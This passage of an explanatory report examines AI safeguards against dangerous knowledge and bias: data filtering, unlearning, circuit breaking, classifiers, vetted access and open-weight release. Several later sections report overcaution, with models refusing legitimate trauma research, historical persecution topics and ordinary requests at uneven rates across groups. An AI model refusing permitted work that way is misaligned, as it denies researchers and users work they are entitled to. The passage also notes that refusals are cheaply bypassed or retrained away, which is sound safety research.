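Moonshot then tested how often the model could find and exploit flaws in real software under controlled conditions. Constantin (2026) reports the company's results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

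| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so its general improvement far outweighed the effect of the filtering.

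A likely reason is that hacking relies on ordinary programming skill. A model that can find a mistake in a program is already part of the way to exploiting it, even if it has read nothing about cyberattacks. Specialised biological facts are harder to work out from general knowledge. Moonshot also built K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model may have kept what the old one had learned about hacking. The scores cannot show how much each factor contributed.

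Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", not to remove the ability entirely. By its own figures, the cuts helped, because K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's model but would have beaten it without them.

### Removing knowledge after training

Developers can also apply unlearning to dangerous knowledge. Many methods adjust the parameters to disrupt the model's processing of hazardous text while preserving its processing of everything else. One method, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues published together with WMDP in 2024, minimises a sum of this form:

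loss = [distance between the model's state on hazardous text and a random target] + α × [distance between its new and old states on harmless text]

The first part of the sum scrambles the model's internal state when it processes text about the unwanted topic. The second part, weighted by α, penalises changes on other topics. If α is too low, the model loses useful abilities, and if it is too high, the unwanted knowledge stays usable.

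Here too, unlearning has often suppressed knowledge without erasing it. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the largest model treated with Li and colleagues' unlearning method regained its medical knowledge with about a thirteenth of the retraining text that the model trained with placeholders needed. A model trained with ordinary document filtering needed only about 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned one. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but they compared it with different safeguards and used larger models.

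As the main alternative to filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which pushes the model's internal state on hazardous text at right angles to its original direction. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia articles quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but it did not restore the missing knowledge in the filtered models. A company that adapted an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore accidentally weaken circuit breaking.

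Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering in that it stopped models from using hazardous information in a supplied document. Models with both safeguards did best overall, but no defence withstood retraining combined with a supplied document.

Developers may also be able to plan for removing dangerous knowledge before training begins. Some researchers, including Ethan Roland and colleagues in 2026, train a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small group of parameters. The developer can then delete those parameters from the public version and keep the complete model for trusted users, without training a second model.

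### Refusals, screening and vetted access

Most people use the strongest models through a company's website or software, so the company can leave knowledge in the model and control what comes out. It can train the model to refuse certain requests and add separate classifiers that check both requests and answers. The company can update a classifier without retraining the model, which lets it respond quickly to a new kind of misuse.

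These controls reduce misuse but do not prevent all of it. According to Rathi and Radford, people have found ways to get past both refusals and classifiers with few resources.

A company can also give different users different levels of access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. Vetting does not necessarily remove every restriction, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) said that the previous version of Mythos had its own safeguards, designed to support work in those fields.

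A company can also limit a model to vetted users while it develops safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class and gave only a handful of organisations access. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released Fable 5 to the public. The change may mean that the safeguards had improved, that the company had become willing to accept more risk, or both.

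Rathi and Radford suggest combining vetted access with filtering, so that the public gets a filtered model and trusted users get one with the full knowledge. They found that most of the effect of filtering appears early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later at a reasonable cost instead of training a second model from scratch. Anyone who got past the public model's safeguards would then have less to find. With Fable and Mythos, the public and restricted versions have the same knowledge, so they differ only in their safeguards.

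### What the safeguards cost legitimate researchers

A screening classifier has the same difficulty as a data filter, because almost all requests are harmless. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

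In an invented example, 100 of a million sessions are malicious and the safeguards trigger in 4%, or 40,000. Even if they catch all 100, the other 39,900 interruptions affect people who meant no harm. Sending a flagged request to a weaker model hurts these users less than refusing it outright, though the answer may be worse.

Safeguards also obstruct some users more often than the average. A novelist or an accountant might never trigger a biology safeguard, while a scientist who studies toxins might do so every day. The research closest to misuse includes work on vaccines and antidotes, so the people safeguards obstruct most may be among those best able to protect the public.

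In August 2026, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to cut false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Most biologists presumably benefited, but specialists in those two fields still needed another way to get help.

Vetted access provides such a route, but the programmes for Mythos 5.2 are for organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large laboratory. Applying also takes time, which matters to someone investigating an outbreak or a cyberattack.

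A person's profession does not show what they intend to do, and Anthropic has blocked some scientists over possible weapons work. A company that gives experts wider access therefore still has reason to monitor their use, but monitoring may deter researchers with confidential data.

### What survives the release of open weights

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, only the safeguards built into them remain, and these differ in how much retraining they withstand.

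| Measure | After the parameters become public |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remains, and has withstood the most retraining |
| Unlearning and circuit breaking | Remain, but have withstood much less retraining |
| Refusal training | Remains, but a user can cheaply undo it |
| Screening classifiers | A user can leave them out |
| Vetted access and monitoring | The developer loses control of both |

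Filtering therefore matters most for open-weight models, although the developer of a closed model could also use it as a second line of defence. Even a well-filtered open model can use documents that someone supplies, and no outside classifier checks them when the model runs on a private computer.

A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model after discovering a problem, which makes testing before release especially important. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, leaving outside testers only 11 days between the two. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes that test AI.

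Open weights also have benefits that restrictions would reduce. Researchers can study the models directly, and hospitals and companies can run them without sending data to anyone else. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find and fix flaws in their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Attackers can use the same models to find those flaws, so the benefit depends partly on whether defenders use them first and can fix what they find.

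The effect of one developer's caution depends on what others release. If an equally capable, unfiltered open model already exists, someone who wants the missing knowledge can download it instead of paying to retrain the filtered one. Restricting access to a closed model has a similar limit. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that open-weight models tended to trail closed ones by 6 to 12 months. At that pace, restricting a model such as Mythos would give defenders up to a year to prepare before anyone could download something comparable.

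## Does removing harmful text work equally well against prejudice and against dangerous knowledge?

Removing text from the training data seems to work better against specialist knowledge than against abusive language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Filtering out toxic text makes a base model less toxic, but in two sets of experiments it also made the model harder to control later. The filters can also discriminate against some minorities, because they flag text by or about them more often than other text. Researchers have several explanations for the difference between knowledge and behaviour, but have tested only some of them directly.

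### A puzzle about filtering

O'Brien and colleagues' filter kept models from learning dual-use biology. But when two other teams filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but not against propensities, which are general ways of behaving, such as trying to comply with a harmful request or using insults, which requires no rare facts.

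They tested this idea on two models with 1.7 billion parameters from one of the other teams. The model trained on filtered text resisted retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of manipulative prompt. These results fit their explanation, but the two models were small, and the biology results came from different models and a different filter.

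Even against dangerous knowledge, removing text gives only limited protection. In *DETER* (2026), a model trained without medical text needed only about 100,000 tokens of it to match an unfiltered model at predicting such text.

### Rare facts and common habits

Another explanation is that dangerous knowledge can be confined to a small number of documents, while prejudice runs through ordinary text. A specialised fact about a virus may appear in a few hundred documents, and a model trained without them cannot easily infer it. By contrast, none of the 100 sentences in the invented nurse example is offensive, so a filter for toxic text would keep them all.

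On this view, how well filtering works depends on how widely the material is spread and how easily a model can reconstruct it, not on whether it counts as knowledge. Hacking knowledge fits this, since it builds on ordinary programming and Moonshot's filtering reduced it only modestly.

This explanation is plausible but is still a hypothesis. A direct test would remove both a prejudice and a set of facts from the same training text, then compare how much of each the model still learned. The experiments on toxic text measured insults and compliance with harmful requests, so they don't show whether filtering would make a model fairer to job applicants.

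### Does a model need to know abuse to avoid it?

A model trained without abusive text may be bad at recognising it. In 2023, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text out of training data made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions on most subjects.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued that such a model is also harder to correct. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measured the overlap for concept i as

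entanglement of i = largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

where each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose the directions for abuse and for heated argument have an entanglement of 0.8. Steering the model one unit away from abuse would also move it 0.8 units away from heated argument, so it might become worse at writing a courtroom scene. In a tiny artificial network, a rare pattern became less entangled with others as the researchers added more examples of it.

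They then trained versions of OLMo 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on C4, a filtered collection of web text. They kept the amount of C4 text the same and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in proportions from 0% to 25%. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means the model has lost more general ability.

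| Training text | Steering | Toxicity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 2.60 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 2.63 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 2.88 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Without steering, training on the toxic posts made the model more toxic. With weak steering, the model trained on them was less than half as toxic as the model trained without them, at almost the same loss. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxicity but did the most damage to general ability. Once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data, adding more made the steered models more toxic again.

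The benefit was less consistent on a second set of prompts, where strong steering of the C4 model and medium steering of the 4chan model gave similar toxicity scores, 13.3 and 14.3, at a similar loss. The benefit also depended on the type of post-training. Adding 10% 4chan text cut toxicity on the first set from 38.9 to 27.5 with training on pairs of better and worse answers, but only from 39.3 to 37.6 with training on example answers.

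These experiments directly support the idea that training a model on some abusive text makes its abusive output easier to suppress, at least when the model is small. They do not show that a model must understand everything it should refuse. For example, the model that Rathi and Radford trained with placeholders still learned to refuse medical questions, probably because the material was unfamiliar to it.

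Abuse may be harder to spot this way, because an abusive sentence can use only familiar words in an unfamiliar way. A further test gave some support to the idea that filtered models rely on unfamiliarity. They could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. The study did not include the same comparison for toxic text, so the contrast between medical and toxic text remains untested.

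### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep the information in a harmful document but present it differently. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. They had a language model rewrite moderately harmful text with explanations of why it was harmful. They turned the worst text into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into moral lessons.

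After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared when the researchers trained them further on harmless mathematics problems, which weakened the safety training.

| Text used in pretraining | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful text added | 33.6% |
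| With refusals also added | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons also added | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest text made the model five percentage points worse than no filtering at all. Maini and colleagues conclude that the model had not learned how to respond to harmful material. But the difference is modest, and the safest text also covered fewer subjects. The later improvements cannot be attributed to exposure alone either, because the added text also demonstrated the behaviour the researchers wanted.

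The researchers got a stronger result by marking harmful passages with a warning label during pretraining and steering the model away from text likely to carry that label. Together with the other measures, this cut the share of harmful requests the model answered to about 8%. The share was about 30% when they introduced the labels only after pretraining.

The two teams agree that removing harmful text is not enough, but they disagree about what to do with that text. Li and colleagues would leave some abuse in its original form and rely on later controls, such as steering. Maini and colleagues consider later controls too fragile and want the base model itself to be safe. The approach of Maini and colleagues suits open-weight models better, because anyone who downloads a model that relies on steering can switch it off and be left with the more toxic version. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests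 a compromise, reporting that adding synthetic text designed to encourage good behaviour helps, without an obvious need to filter the rest.

### Filters that discriminate

Toxicity filters are themselves biased against some dialects. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that programs for detecting hate speech were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. In 2021, Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the list of banned words that Google had used to clean C4. Filtering with this list had removed about 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6% in White American English. The "clean" text in Li and colleagues' experiment came from C4, so it was already missing many documents in African American English.

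That year, Johannes Welbl and colleagues showed that reducing toxicity made language models worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of imbalance in 12 public training collections, where African American English made up as little as 0.007% of documents. Most of the filters tested were more likely to keep text in mainstream White English than text in African American English. A model trained on such a collection would learn about speakers of the dialect largely from what other people had written, which might strengthen its prejudice against them, though this is conjecture.

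*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) tested seven filters on web pages that mentioned people listed in a public database. The word list used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. All five filters aimed at harmful language removed mentions of women at least slightly more often than mentions of men, but four of them removed less than 1% of mentions for any group. Part of the gap arose because the Western women whose mentions were removed most often were pornographic actors. A filter can therefore leave a model with less text about women even if each removal is defensible.

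Two filters that screened for quality instead of harm removed far more text, and more of it was about men. They were also poor at removing toxic text. One discarded 15% of sentences but kept about 90% of those the harm filters flagged.

The same prejudices can return after training, when classifiers screen a chatbot's requests and answers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training filters with three such classifiers. The table shows how often the C4 word list and the three classifiers flagged sentences mentioning different groups.

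| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

These rates are high because the researchers included only sentences that at least one training filter had already flagged. The rates therefore do not show how often a classifier would block an ordinary sentence about a woman. A list of racist and misogynist slurs showed the opposite pattern for transgender people, flagging 3.5% of sentences that mentioned them and 5.7% of those that mentioned cisgender people.

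Two linguistics students reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones the filters flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences the filters disagreed on, so the filters' usual error rate is probably lower. But some mistakes were obvious, such as when one filter flagged a description of how doctors examine warts.

### Refusals that hide history

Text about persecution often contains the slurs, threats and violence that filters are built to detect. A model trained without this text may learn less about the Holocaust or lynching, and a chatbot that refuses to discuss these subjects keeps students from getting the information the model did learn.

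Rewriting preserves some of this history but can soften it. One web page cited by Maini and colleagues describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and explains that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a parent tells a child that people "did very hurtful things to others". The excerpt in the paper mentions racism, but not Duluth, the date or the souvenirs.

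There is little evidence on how often chatbots refuse to discuss persecution. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that models refused some descriptions of historical events. It also warns that OpenAI and others are replacing refusals with safer summaries, which often obscure atrocities. These omissions are harder to notice than a refusal because the user still gets an answer.

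Refusals have also obstructed research on recent violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked models to identify themes in interviews with shooting survivors. The models refused 44% of requests on average, mostly because they classified the descriptions as too graphic. African American English and discussions of race also often led to refusals, even though the speakers were not being abusive.

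Naming a group is sometimes enough to make a model refuse. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B treated the statement "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" as potentially discriminatory and refused to respond. But differences between groups were small overall. After adjusting for how often each group appeared in toxic prompts, the largest were about one percentage point in that model and two in another.

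### Do refusals affect some people more than others?

Unequal refusals can affect the people a request is about or the people who make it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied the first kind in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 800 requests for demeaning text and changed only the target, using 41 groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused more often when the target was Jewish, Muslim or Mexican than when it was Taoist, French or American. Two of the three also protected transgender people more than men or women. Safety training may have focused on the groups that face the most abuse, which is understandable but leaves other groups less protected.

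Models that process images can also refuse questions about people of some races more often than others. *VISTA* (2026) found that Phi-3.5-Vision refused to answer questions about 64.7% of the Asian people and 49.1% of the Middle Eastern people in images. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. The other four models hardly ever refused.

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported in 2024 that three models gave less accurate answers and refused more often when users described themselves as less educated, less fluent in English or from outside the United States. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two newer models to respond to the beginnings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences. Gemma 3 12B failed to respond properly 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be a Black man than a White man, while Qwen3-VL 8B never refused.

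Only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt, so most failures did not look like safety refusals. Unfinished sentences may often have confused the model, but confusion alone cannot explain the racial gap, because the sentences were the same for every user.

In Haq and Saldías's counts, Gemma evaded 630 requests when the user said he was Black, compared with 116 when the prompt had an instruction in African American English and 95 when the instruction was in standard English. Leaving out the self-description, as both instruction prompts did, may account for most of the drop. Haq and Saldías also conclude that writing in dialect gets around the model's safeguards, but the drop was slightly larger with standard English.
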